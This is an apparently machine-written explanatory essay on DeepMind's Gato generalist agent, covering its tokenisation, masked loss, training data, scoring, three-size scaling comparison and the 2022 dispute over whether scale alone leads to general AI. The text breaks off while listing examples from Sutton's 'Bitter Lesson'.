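# Gato's scaling results and the 2022 dispute over whether scale leads to general AI

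## What Gato was and how it was trained

Gato was a neural network that could play Atari video games, move simulated robots and a real robot arm, write captions for pictures and hold a simple conversation. DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, published it on 12 May 2022. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed et al., 2022) gives the technical account. Most game-playing and robot-controlling networks at the time were specialists, each trained on a single task (one game, level or robot problem) or a single domain (a family of tasks, such as the Atari games). Gato was a generalist that used one network, with one set of parameters, for 604 tasks. Parameters (or weights) are the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. Gato had 1.18 billion, and DeepMind trained two smaller versions for comparison.

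Two days after publication, co-author Nando de Freitas wrote that general AI was now "all about scale", and people then argued publicly about whether Gato's results supported this claim. Scale covers the size of the network, the amount of training data and the computation used for training. General AI, or AGI, means roughly AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks, though the people arguing did not agree on a definition.

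Gato was trained by imitation learning, also called behaviour cloning. DeepMind took recordings of agents that already performed well, called experts, and trained the network to predict what they did next. Most of the experts had been trained by reinforcement learning, the more familiar way to produce a game-playing agent, in which the agent acts, collects rewards and adjusts itself by trial and error. Gato's own training involved no trial and error. Its new element was the breadth of the recordings and the format that let one network learn from all of them.

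### From pixels and torques to tokens

A language model is trained to predict each token, a small unit of text such as a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Reed and colleagues trained Gato the same way, but used tokens to represent what a game player or robot observes and does as well as text.

A standard tokeniser split text into subwords from a fixed list of 32,000, each with its own number. Images were divided into square patches, 16 pixels on a side, ordered left to right and top to bottom. Patches had no numbers in the list. Instead, a small image-processing component converted each one directly into a vector, a row of numbers of the same length as the vectors that represented subwords. Gato could therefore take images as input but not produce them.

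Button presses are already whole numbers, so Gato uses them unchanged, in a range from 0 to 1,023. The lowest-numbered text tokens use the same range, so the same number can represent a word fragment in one sequence and a joystick direction in another, depending on the surrounding tokens.

Joint angles and motor torques vary continuously, so the tokeniser has to round them. A logarithmic formula first compresses any reading that can fall outside the range from −1 to 1 into that range. The tokeniser then divides the range into 1,024 equal bins, each about 0.002 wide, and numbers them from 32,000 upwards so that they do not overlap with the text tokens. A torque of 0.3 falls in bin 665 and becomes token 32,665. To act, the system reverses the conversion and sends the motor a value within about 0.001 of the original.

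The order of tokens is fixed. Each timestep consists of the observation tokens (what the agent senses), a separator, and then the action tokens. Timesteps follow one another until the end of the episode, which is one complete attempt at a task, such as a full game.

This format uses many tokens for each image. One example image in the paper's appendix measures 80 by 64 pixels, which makes five patches by four, or 20 tokens. The separator and a single button press bring the timestep to 22 tokens. Gato's context window, the stretch of sequence that the network can take into account at once, held 1,024 tokens, enough for 46 such timesteps. At fifteen decisions a second, a common rate for Atari agents, 46 timesteps cover about three seconds of play.

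Gato's short memory was partly due to how it encoded each timestep, and a transformer doesn't require that encoding. In *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*, Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) built JAT, a smaller open model based on Gato that uses exactly two vectors per timestep, one for the whole observation and one for the whole action. By their count, JAT's window covers 19 times as many Atari timesteps as Gato's, and over 25 times as many in Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm.

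### The network and its loss

Gato's network was a decoder-only transformer, the architecture behind the large language models of the period. It was a stack of identical layers, 24 in the largest version. In each layer, every position in the sequence gathered information from earlier positions but not later ones. The network then output a probability for each possible next token.

Training adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next receives a higher probability. The quantity to be reduced is the loss. For one token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer: 0.69 if that probability was one half, 0.11 if it was nine tenths. A language model adds this up over every token. Gato's loss skips most of them:

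$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

This is the loss for one training sequence, and the loss for a batch adds up its sequences. T is the length of the sequence (1,024 tokens), x_t is the token at position t, and p is the probability that the network gives to that token after processing all the earlier ones. The mask m_t equals 1 where the token is text or part of an expert's action and 0 everywhere else, so the model uses image patches and joint readings as context but isn't trained to predict them.

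In the example above, one token in 22 is a target, but the proportion varies considerably between tasks. A simulated body with 17 joint readings, six motors and no camera would use 24 tokens per timestep, including the separator, and six of them would be targets. In plain text, every token is a target.

Reed and colleagues did not test their choice to leave observations out of Gato's loss. Predicting the next screen as well might teach a network more about how a game works, or the extra task might interfere. Gallouédec and colleagues ran the comparison with JAT on six tasks, weighting the observation loss by κ and the action loss by 1 − κ. The model scored 94.5% of expert level without observation prediction and 99.1% with κ at 0.005. With κ at 0.5, the highest value they tried, it did worse than without observation prediction. Six tasks is a small sample, and the model already did well on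 them, so the result shows only that giving observation prediction a small weight can help, though it suggests that Gato's loss discarded something useful.

DeepMind trained the largest model for a million steps, with 512 sequences per batch, on a 16-by-16 block of Google's TPU v3 chips. Training took about four days. Multiplying the steps, batch size and sequence length gives about 524 billion tokens, including masked ones.

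### Prompts, fine-tuning and new tasks

A network trained on many tasks needs input that identifies the current one. The first observation is often enough, since a Pong screen looks like nothing else. But every Meta-World task shows the same robot arm and takes the same kind of action, whether the goal is to open a drawer or press a button. Reed and colleagues therefore borrowed prompting from language models, rather than attaching a label to each task. A prompt is opening text that people give a language model to steer how it continues.

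A quarter of the training sequences began with a segment from another episode by the same expert on the same task. Half of these segments came from the end of the episode, where the completed goal is usually visible, and half from a random point. At run time, Gato's input began with a recorded demonstration instead.

DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022), a web summary with the same title as the paper, describes the loop Gato uses to control a game or robot. The system tokenises the demonstration, then appends the first observation from the environment. The network generates the action one token at a time, each depending on the last, so an action for a robot with six motors takes six tokens. The system decodes these tokens and sends the action to the environment, which advances one timestep and returns a new observation to be added to the end of the sequence. As the episode continues, the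 context window slides forward and eventually no longer includes the demonstration.

It is unclear how much the prompt contributed. In early tests, Reed and colleagues found that prompts helped little, and they attributed this to the context being too short to hold enough of a demonstration to be informative. Gallouédec and colleagues found that JAT, which uses no prompt, could still identify the requested task in most cases. It failed completely at some Meta-World tasks, including basketball, which they suspect was due to confusion between tasks.

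A large language model can often learn an unfamiliar task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Gato could not usefully do this with control tasks, so its developers had to train it further to test it on new ones. The first, broad training is called pretraining, and the further training, on a small set of examples of one task, is called fine-tuning. To make the test fair, the developers kept the data for a few "held-out" tasks out of pretraining. If a pretrained network learns a held-out task from fewer demonstrations than an untrained one needs, its training on the other tasks has helped. This is called transfer. Transfer can also be negative, when training on some tasks makes a network worse at another.

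### What the training data contained

Of the 604 tasks, 596 were control tasks, with 63 million recorded episodes in total. The other eight were datasets of text or of text with images. Most of the control demonstrations came from trained agents. For most sources, DeepMind kept only episodes whose return (the total reward over the episode) was at least 80% of the expert return, which is the best average the expert sustained over a long run of episodes.

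| Source | Content | Tasks | Share of training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari | Console games, in two sets | 79 | 19.5% |
| DeepMind Control Suite | Simulated bodies that balance, reach or walk, in four versions | 110 | 17.8% |
| DeepMind Lab | First-person 3D mazes and puzzles | 254 | 9.4% |
| BabyAI | Grid worlds with written instructions | 46 | 9.1% |
| Meta-World | Simulated robot arm | 45 | 9.0% |
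| Modular RL | Simulated walkers with varied bodies | 38 | 8.2% |
| Procgen | Games with randomly generated levels | 16 | 5.3% |
| RGB Stacking | Block stacking, simulated and on a real arm | 2 | 2.7% |
| Three smaller sources | Sokoban puzzles, a 3D playroom, object manipulation | 6 | 4.3% |
| **All control** | | **596** | **85.3%** |
| MassiveText | Web pages, books, news and code | 1 | 6.7% |
| M3W | Web pages with their images | 1 | 4.0% |
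| Six image-and-text sets | Captions, and questions about pictures | 6 | 4.0% |
| **All vision and language** | | **8** | **14.7%** |

(Rounding accounts for small differences in the totals.)

The last column gives each source's average share of a training batch. DeepMind set these shares partly by hand, and they have little to do with how much data each source supplied. Two of the four Control Suite versions, those in which the experimenters randomly varied the simulated bodies, supplied well over half of all episodes but only about 6% of the training samples. Atari supplied around 92,000 episodes, less than 1% of the total, but nearly a fifth of the samples. The network must therefore have been trained on the Atari recordings about fifty times, and on much of the Control Suite data at most once.

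Because of the mask, the 85.3% figure also overstates how much control dominated the learning. Suppose every control sequence looked like the 22-token game example. In a thousand training sequences, the 853 from control would contain about 39,000 targets, while the 67 from MassiveText, where every token is a target, would contain nearly 69,000. Control tasks without images have far more targets, so control's true share was higher than this estimate. Still, language modeling made up a larger share of the predictions that went into the loss than the table suggests.

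### The expert-normalised score

Scores from different tasks do not compare directly. A good result in one Atari game is 20 points and in another 20,000, and a walking robot's reward has no points at all. Reed and colleagues put them on a common footing with an expert-normalised score:

$$\text{score} = 100\% \times \frac{G - R}{E - R}$$

G is Gato's average return on the task over 50 attempts, R is the return of an agent that acts at random, and E is the expert's return. Suppose random play earns 200 points in a game, the expert earns 5,200 and Gato earns 3,200. Gato is then 3,000 points above random play and the expert is 5,000 above it, so Gato's score is 60%. An agent that does worse than random gets a negative score, and one that beats its expert gets more than 100%.

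The weaker the expert, the easier it is to score well on this measure. In the game Asterix, the expert that Gallouédec and colleagues trained for JAT's dataset averaged about 3,700 points, while R2D2, a reinforcement-learning agent from 2019, reached about 999,000. A model that copied JAT's expert perfectly would score 100% against it and less than 0.4% against R2D2. Across the Atari games, JAT reached 14.1% of its experts' level, which corresponded to 37.6% of human performance.

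The averaging method also affects the result. JAT scores 14.1% under one method of combining the games and 31.1% under a plain average of its normalised scores on the same benchmark. Outsiders cannot recalculate Gato's scores, since Gallouédec and colleagues had no access to the random and expert returns behind them and had to substitute their own. An expert-normalised score from the Gato paper is therefore best read as a measure of how well the network copied a particular teacher. It is a weak guide to absolute skill and unreliable for comparing Gato with another laboratory's model.

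### Scaling laws, and why DeepMind tried the recipe on control

Gato put robot torques through a language-model pipeline because language models had gained new abilities as they grew. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) traced the growth of these models from 100 million parameters to 17 billion within a few years, and presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion. GPT-3 could perform a new task from a handful of examples in its prompt. This ability rose steeply with model size, although even the largest version failed at some tasks. By early 2022 the largest language models had more than 500 billion parameters, while Gato had 1.18 billion.

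Behind the growth stood a regularity. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's performance, normally its loss, from its size, its data or the computation spent on it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes on web text and found that, with enough data, the loss followed

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

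where N is the number of parameters (leaving out those that store the vocabulary and positions) and N_c is a constant. Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by about 0.95. The gain per doubling is small, but it kept coming over several orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network hardly mattered. On this formula a fifteenfold increase, which is about the distance from the smallest Gato to the largest, would lower the loss on text by roughly 19%.

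A formula of this kind lets a laboratory train a few cheap models and estimate what an expensive one will do. The estimates are not always right. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and arrived at a different form:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β come from the fit. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is not fully predictable. The middle term is the loss added when the network is too small, and the last term is the loss added when there is too little data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised using a tenfold increase in computation mostly to enlarge the model, with 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion.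 They tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that used the same computation as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but trained on more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests.

Hoffmann and colleagues' result became a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts GPT-3 and Gopher at only one or two, while Gato, with its 524 billion tokens, had about 440. The comparison is rough because the rule was fitted to text and most of Gato's tokens were masked observations, many of them repeated. Still, it suggests that Gato did not share the fault Hoffmann and colleagues had found in the language models of the time, which were too large for the amount of data they were trained on. More recent work continues to refine the fit. *Skaling* (2026) adds a single term that links size and data, and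 reduces the error of Chinchilla-style predictions by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

Reed and colleagues drew directly on this work to argue for using a single sequence model. Such a model saves researchers from designing a network for each domain, they argued, and can learn from any data that fits into a sequence. Its performance also keeps improving even at the largest model sizes, datasets and amounts of computation yet tried. They hypothesised that one could train an agent to be generally capable on a large number of tasks, and that this agent would then adapt to more tasks with little extra data.

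It was a reasonable bet, but the evidence for it came from text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model whose slope can change from one setting to another. A slope measured on web pages might therefore not hold for button presses. Later work is somewhat reassuring. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov trained transformers to predict random walks on graphs and still found scaling laws, even though the data had none of the statistical structure that many researchers thought caused the laws in language.

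The harder problem is that a scaling law for loss does not describe how skill at each task changes with scale. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that the loss of language models can fall along a smooth curve while performance on single tasks improves steadily, levels off or gets worse. Averages can hide these differences, and Reed and colleagues compared their three models using expert-normalised scores averaged within each domain and then across domains.

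## The comparison of three model sizes

DeepMind trained Gato at three sizes, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, to see how much a larger network would help. The largest model had about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. *A Generalist Agent* presents the result in a single graph under the heading of scaling laws, which is the paper's most direct evidence on scale.

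### The models and what they cost

The models differed in depth (the number of layers) and width (the length of the vector that represents each token inside the network). All three used the same batch size and sequence length, so each processed 524 billion tokens over a million training steps.

| | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 79 million | 364 million | 1.18 billion |
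| Layers | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| Width | 768 | 1,536 | 2,048 |
| Training tokens | 524 billion | 524 billion | 524 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 6,640 | about 1,440 | about 444 |
| Computation (operations) | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 3.7 × 10²¹ |

The last three rows are calculated from the published settings, assuming that every model ran for the full million steps. Computation here means the number of additions and multiplications in training. Researchers usually approximate it as six per parameter per token, with two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

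The Gato training runs were small even for 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues give 5.76 × 10²³ operations for training the language model Gopher, about 155 times as many as for the largest Gato. One of their experiments included test runs of 3 × 10²¹ operations, so DeepMind's language researchers used nearly as much compute on a single test run as the Gato team used on its main model.

The three models differed in shape and peak learning rate as well as size. The middle model was twice as wide as the smallest and 50% deeper, while the largest was twice as deep as the middle one and a third wider. The peak learning rate sets how large the adjustments to the parameters can be. These differences are not unusual, and Kaplan and colleagues had found that a transformer's shape hardly affects its loss on text. But nobody had checked whether the same holds for a network that plays Atari and moves robot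 arms.

### One number per model

To draw the graph, Reed and colleagues had to reduce each model's results on hundreds of control tasks to one number. They averaged the expert-normalised scores within each domain, and then averaged the domain results:

$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}s_{k,i}\right)$$

Here s is the score on task i of domain k, n_k is the number of tasks in that domain, and K is the number of domains. The calculation excludes text, captions and chat, so the graph does not show whether Gato's language improved with size.

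Averaging by domain stops the domains with the most tasks from dominating the result, but it gives each task in a small domain far more influence than each task in a large one. Suppose one domain has 254 tasks with an average score of 90%, and another has a single task with a score of 30%. The average over all 255 tasks is almost 90%, but the average over the two domains is 60%. In Gato's data, DeepMind Lab supplied 254 tasks and counted as one domain, while the Sokoban, playroom and object-manipulation sources supplied six tasks between them and counted as three. A model that improved only on those six tasks could raise the overall score more than one that improved by the same amount on all 254 DeepMind Lab tasks.

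The graph, Figure 8 in the paper, plots this score against the number of tokens processed, with one curve for each model. The larger models scored higher at the same number of tokens. Reed and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent, but they did not print the values behind the curves. They also did not break the comparison down by domain, so readers cannot tell whether the extra parameters helped in every domain or mainly in a few.

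Comparing the models at equal tokens favours the larger one, because it uses more computation per token. The smallest model used as much computation in its full million steps as the largest used in its first 67,000. For a fixed amount of computation, the fair comparison is between the smallest model at the end of training and the largest at step 67,000. Reed and colleagues did not make that comparison, and their curves would not settle it, because the learning rate in all three runs fell slowly over the full million steps. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a language model stopped partway through such a schedule has a higher loss than one whose schedule was planned to end there. The largest Gato's results at step 67,000 would therefore probably understate what it could achieve in a run planned to be that short.

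Figure 8 therefore supports the claim that a bigger Gato learned more from the same data, but it does not show that a bigger network was the best way to use more computation.

### Whether the 20-to-1 rule applies

DeepMind trained Gato on 444 tokens per parameter, 22 times the roughly 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues recommend for text. Taken literally, their rule implies that DeepMind should have trained a much larger network on fewer tokens.

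The ratio follows from their formula for the loss, with its terms A/N^α for size and B/D^β for data. With a fixed amount of computation, the product of N and D is fixed, so a larger network must see fewer tokens. When the two exponents are equal, the loss is lowest at

$$\frac{D}{N} = \left(\frac{B}{A}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) says that the familiar ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter would result if B were about 2.85 times A and α were about 0.35, since 2.85 raised to the power 1/0.35 is about 20.

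So the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from constants fitted to text, and other data could have quite different constants. The ratio varies even for text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites several studies confirming that parameters and data should grow together, including one that found higher-quality text needed fewer tokens per parameter.

Gato's data differed from text in more basic ways. Observations were masked, so if every control sequence looked like the earlier 22-token game example, only about a tenth of all tokens would have been prediction targets. The largest model would then have had around 45 targets per parameter, much closer to the language rule's 20. The true figure was higher because many control tasks have no images. Training also made many passes over the Atari recordings, while the language rule assumes fresh data throughout.

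Later research on imitation suggests that the best ratio for a model like Gato may be far above 20. In *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024) used 8.6 years of recorded human play from *Bleeding Edge*, a four-against-four video game. They trained transformers of many sizes to predict the players' next actions from the screen. In one version, each timestep had 540 image tokens and 16 action tokens, so only about 3% of the tokens were targets. Pearce and colleagues note that this is close to Gato's format.

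The best model sizes were very small. With 10¹⁸ operations, a network with 2 million parameters reached the lowest loss, and with 10¹⁹ operations, one with 11 million did. Dividing the computation by six times the number of parameters gives the number of tokens, which is roughly 42,000 per parameter for the smaller network and 14,000 for the larger. Pearce and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on the same recordings and tokens, changing only the prediction target to the next screen. The best sizes were then 27 million and 110 million parameters, at about 230 and 140 tokens per parameter.

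They attributed the difference partly to the sparse loss and partly to actions being coarser targets than image patches, since a player may hold "forward" to chase an enemy, flee from one or reach a checkpoint. To test this explanation, they trained small networks to predict characters in Shakespeare's text. They then made the loss sparser by scoring only the last of every 16 characters, and made the targets coarser by merging the 128 possible characters into two groups. In the original setup, the best model size grew as computation to the power 0.63. With both changes, the exponent fell to 0.15, so nearly all extra computation should go into more data.

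The best model sizes also depended on the encoding. They rose considerably when Pearce and colleagues fed each screen into the transformer as one vector instead of 540 tokens, and the exponent for model size went from 0.32 to 0.66. A tokenised network runs its layers hundreds of times for each action, so even a small one does a lot of calculation.

Gato falls between these cases, with perhaps 20 image tokens per frame in some games, none in many robot tasks, and ordinary text mixed in. No one has fitted a scaling law to its particular mixture. The *Bleeding Edge* figures come from one game and from budgets at least 370 times smaller than that of the largest Gato, and Pearce and colleagues note that most of their action-predicting models were still improving when training stopped, so I would not extend their curve to Gato's scale. But given their result, we can't tell from the 20-to-1 rule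 whether Gato, at 444 tokens per parameter, had more data than its size required or less.

The high ratio of tokens to parameters also had a practical reason. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes language models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter as deliberately overtrained, because a small model is cheaper to run after training. DeepMind similarly limited Gato's size so that it could control a real robot without delay.

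### Size and learning from a few demonstrations

Reed and colleagues also tested how model size affected adaptation to new objects. In the RGB Stacking tasks, a robot arm must stack a red object on a blue one and ignore a green one. The objects have awkward shapes, and a grip that works for one may fail for another. DeepMind kept the test shapes out of pretraining, then fine-tuned the three models on varying numbers of demonstrations with those shapes and measured their success in simulation.

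The largest model reached the expert's success rate after ten episodes. The 79-million-parameter model did clearly worse than the other two. Overall, larger models needed fewer demonstrations, and Reed and colleagues concluded that the extra capacity helped the network reuse what it had learned in pretraining.

The 364-million-parameter model broke the pattern by getting worse after fine-tuning on a single episode. Reed and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, meaning that the network learned the details of that one demonstration at the expense of its general skill. This is plausible, since one episode shows only one set of starting positions and one route to the goal, but it doesn't explain why the middle model suffered most. If large networks overfit more easily, the largest model should have got worse too, and if pretraining protects large networks, the smallest should have been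 the most vulnerable. With only one demonstration to learn from, the result may have depended heavily on which one was chosen.

This test is more informative about general ability than Figure 8 because it measures learning instead of performance on tasks the network was trained on. But its scope is narrow, since the models had already been trained to stack objects and only the shapes were new. Reed and colleagues used only the 364-million-parameter version in their other tests on held-out tasks to save computation, so the paper has no evidence on how size affects learning a different kind of task.

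### What three points can support

Pearce and colleagues place Gato among several studies of games and robots that trained a few model sizes and confirmed that bigger was better. They contrast this with language modelling, where researchers can choose the best model size for a compute budget and predict the loss before training. Part of the difference is the number of models trained. Hoffmann and colleagues trained 400-odd models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and varied the amount of data separately from model size.

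Gato's scaling comparison used three models and one amount of data. Reed and colleagues did not fit a formula to the results, and they could hardly have tested one with so few points. A power law that levels off has three adjustable constants: the level it approaches, the starting distance from that level, and the rate of approach. Three points are generally just enough to determine those constants, leaving none to check whether the formula is right.

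Even after training 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues were left with considerable uncertainty about the best model size for Gopher's compute budget. They estimated it in three ways. The formula-based method gave 40 billion parameters, but they built Chinchilla with 70 billion.

Each Gato size also came from a single training run. In the paper's model card, a standard form that documents how developers built and evaluated a model, Reed and colleagues say that repeating the full evaluation with several models would have cost too much. They also report no statistically significant differences between models when they checked subsets of the tasks. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the order of the three curves, but it could still affect measurements of the gaps between them and projections based on those gaps.

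The choice of score also makes projection harder. A network may beat its expert on some tasks, but imitation alone cannot raise its average score over many tasks far above 100% of the expert's. The curve therefore has to flatten, whatever its shape between 79 million and 1.18 billion parameters. When it does, it will be impossible to tell from the score whether the network has stopped improving or has no more expert behaviour to copy.

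The larger models may have done better simply because they had more room to store hundreds of skills without interference. Averaged over 604 tasks, the smallest model had about 130,000 parameters per task and the largest nearly 2 million. The larger models could also have done better by learning structure that the tasks share. Either explanation would fit the rising curve in Figure 8, which cannot distinguish between them because every task in it was part of the training data.

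Language researchers avoid some of these difficulties by measuring loss, which has no such ceiling and is very easy to record. DeepMind could not simply do the same because, according to the model card, loss on held-out validation data did not correlate well with return on held-out tasks. The team reported returns instead. This matters for any argument that applies language-model scaling laws to Gato, because those laws predict loss, and a lower loss did not reliably indicate a better agent here.

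An agent's loss may not track its success at a task. Suppose a robot matches its expert's action at 99 steps out of 100 but opens its gripper too early at the remaining step. Its average loss may be very low, even though it drops the block every time. Conversely, an agent that walks around the left side of a table when the expert went right has a high loss but still reaches its destination.

Other work found a much closer link between loss and performance. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023) covers networks of many sizes that copied expert agents in Atari games and NetHack, a complex dungeon game. Both the loss and the average return followed power laws or variations of them, and the fitted laws accurately predicted the performance of larger NetHack agents. Pearce and colleagues took pairs of loss and return from that study's graphs and found correlations stronger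 than −0.94 in every game they examined, so a lower loss almost always came with a higher score.

Pearce and colleagues attribute the weaker correlations in earlier research to small, fixed datasets. A network that sees the same examples repeatedly begins to overfit, and slight overfitting can raise the validation loss without hurting the agent's play. Some of Gato's data fits that description. But the two findings are compatible, because the model card concerns tasks that Gato had not trained on, while the game study tested agents on games they had learned, all with frequent rewards. Loss seems to be a good guide to how well a network plays a game when it has plenty of fresh data for that game, but a doubtful guide to how it will handle a new task.

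### A scaling law for robots

By 2026 researchers had fitted and tested a scaling law on robot data, which shows how much more evidence a forecast needs. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained a family of world models, networks that predict what will happen after a given action, on 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 23 public datasets and 12 kinds of robot. To control a robot, the system is given a picture of the desired result, predicts the outcomes of many possible action sequences and picks the one that comes closest. Unlike Gato, it does not copy an expert, so its results do not transfer directly to Gato, although its method of measuring scale does.

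The models ranged from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, and the training runs used from 2 × 10¹⁹ to 9.5 × 10²² operations, a factor of nearly 5,000. Zholus and colleagues held the learning rate constant and branched off short final phases at different points, instead of letting the rate fall on one long schedule, so they had properly finished models at many compute budgets. They measured each model's error when predicting nine steps ahead in scenes that were not in its training data, and kept the best result from any model size at each level of computation.

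They then fitted four candidate formulas to models of up to 2 billion parameters and checked which one best predicted the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion models. The winner was

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{\alpha-\gamma \ln C}$$

where C is the computation and E the error that would remain however much was spent. The extra term, γ ln C, lets the rate of improvement change as computation grows. On recordings from a real robot, this formula missed the larger models' errors by 0.0006, against 0.0020 for an ordinary power law.

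That small gap grows with compute. At 10²² operations, both published formulas for the real-robot data give an error of about 0.234. At 10²⁴, the ordinary power law gives 0.208 and the winning formula 0.219, so the power law predicts nearly twice as much improvement. Only the results from the held-out larger models gave a reason to prefer one formula over the other. The winning formula also implies that the models were already close to the lowest error they could reach with their current data and training method.

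Lower prediction error usually meant better control. In simulated reaching tasks, success rose steadily with computation. On the real robot, going from 4 billion to 8 billion parameters raised the success rate from 60% to 67% for grasping, from 30% to 50% for lifting, and from 21% to 27% for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere.

The link failed at first on a task that required the arm to go around an obstacle. Smaller models often beat larger ones, a problem that the smooth law for prediction error had not revealed. A 300-million-parameter model, for example, did better than one with a billion. Zholus and colleagues suspected that the models had been trained to predict too few steps ahead. When they lengthened the predictions in the final phase of training from two steps to ten and added sharper images, larger models did better again.

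The results were different again for pushing an object to a target, where no model of any size succeeded until training reached about 10²² operations. Beyond that point, models of all sizes began to succeed. A sweep that ended at 3.7 × 10²¹ operations, the amount used to train the largest Gato, would have shown only failures.

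## The case that general AI is a matter of scale

DeepMind published Gato on 12 May 2022. The next day the journalist Tristan Greene responded with an opinion article in The Next Web, *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI makes me fear humans will never achieve AGI* (2022). Greene admired the system but denied that it was a step towards general AI, which he thought unlikely to arrive in our lifetimes. On 14 May Nando de Freitas, a lead researcher at DeepMind and a co-author of the Gato paper, replied in a short Twitter thread.

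De Freitas presented the thread as his own opinion. The Next Web, which reprinted it with a reply from Greene, noted that DeepMind had called Gato a generalist but had not claimed that it was capable of general intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had argued for years that neural networks alone would not be enough, devoted the first issue of a newsletter to rebutting de Freitas. By 23 May, MIT Technology Review's *The Hype Around DeepMind's New AI Model Misses What's Actually Cool About It* (2022) had described some researchers as carried away and used de Freitas's thread as its example.

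### What de Freitas claimed

De Freitas wrote the thread's best-known words, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!", in a post that also listed work beyond building a larger Gato. Models had to become bigger, safer, more efficient with computation and faster at sampling (producing outputs), with smarter memory, more modalities (kinds of input and output), "INNOVATIVE DATA" and both online and offline learning. He called these "scaling challenges" and said that solving them would deliver AGI.

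Most items on the list correspond to known weaknesses of Gato. The need for fast sampling on a real robot, for instance, had limited the model's size. More modalities could have included sound or video, which Gato did not handle. Gato learned offline, meaning from recordings, whereas an agent learning online learns from the results of its own actions.

Memory is the only item for which de Freitas named a method. In the earlier Atari example, Gato's context window held about three seconds of play. A full minute would take 19,800 tokens, about 19 times as many as the window held. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a window 19 times as long needs about 370 times as many comparisons in every layer. De Freitas suggested S4, a kind of network introduced by Stanford researchers the year before. S4 keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of comparing every pair of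 tokens, so the computation it needs grows roughly in proportion to the length of the sequence.

S4 is a different architecture from the transformer, so de Freitas was using "scale" in a broader sense than in the scaling laws, which hold the network's design more or less fixed. In the thread, the term also covers new designs meant to let a network take in more. Marcus disagreed with him but acknowledged that de Freitas knew size alone would not be enough.

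The broader meaning of "scaling" makes the claim more plausible but harder to test. If learning from experience and a new kind of memory both count as scaling, few future advances could show that general AI needed something else.

De Freitas wrote that research on greater memory was needed but "philosophy about symbols" was not. The phrase refers to an old dispute about whether intelligence requires built-in machinery for handling symbols, such as the variables in algebra or the rules of logic. Marcus was the best-known defender of the view that it does. De Freitas replied that symbols are tools in the world, and that large networks have no trouble creating and manipulating them. On this view, a network can learn to use algebra as people do, by encountering it in the world, without a specially designed algebra module. De Freitas gave no evidence for this in the thread, but it is his most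 definite claim there, and it would be wrong if general AI turned out to need hand-built symbolic parts.

De Freitas ended the thread by saying that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a prominent advocate of larger networks, was right, though he didn't say about what. He wrote that Rich Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, was right too, but that he found Sutton's "bitter" lesson sweet. He said he had learned the lesson a decade earlier from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

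### What the Gato paper claimed

*A Generalist Agent* is more cautious, granting that no agent can be expected to excel at every imaginable control task, especially tasks far from its training data. Reed and colleagues hypothesize that developers can build a broadly capable agent by scaling up data, computation and parameters, while continually widening the range of training tasks without losing performance on the old ones. The long-term aim is to cover "any task, behavior and embodiment of interest", where an embodiment is a particular body, such as a robot arm. They also suggest that language could link bodies that otherwise have nothing in common, so an agent could combine familiar skills in new ways when told to.

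"A Generalist Agent" concludes that researchers can build a useful general-purpose agent by scaling up and iterating on "this same basic approach". That is a weaker claim than de Freitas's. A household robot that could learn most chores from a few demonstrations would be a useful general-purpose agent, but it might be unable to write a legal brief or design an experiment. In the paper, fine-tuning is also a normal way to teach the agent something new, so a person still has to choose the task and collect the demonstrations.

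Reed and colleagues predicted from scaling-law trends that performance on all tasks, explicitly including dialogue, would rise with parameters, data and computation. Their own comparison of three model sizes measured only control tasks, so the prediction about dialogue went beyond Gato's results. It was still reasonable, given what other laboratories had found with language models.

### Sutton's lesson

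Sutton set out the lesson in "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay from 2019. Over 70 years of AI research, he argued, general methods that make use of more computation had ended up far ahead of methods that build in human knowledge of a problem. He gave four main examples:

- In chess, Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 largely through massive search, while many researchers had been trying to capture how strong players understand the game.
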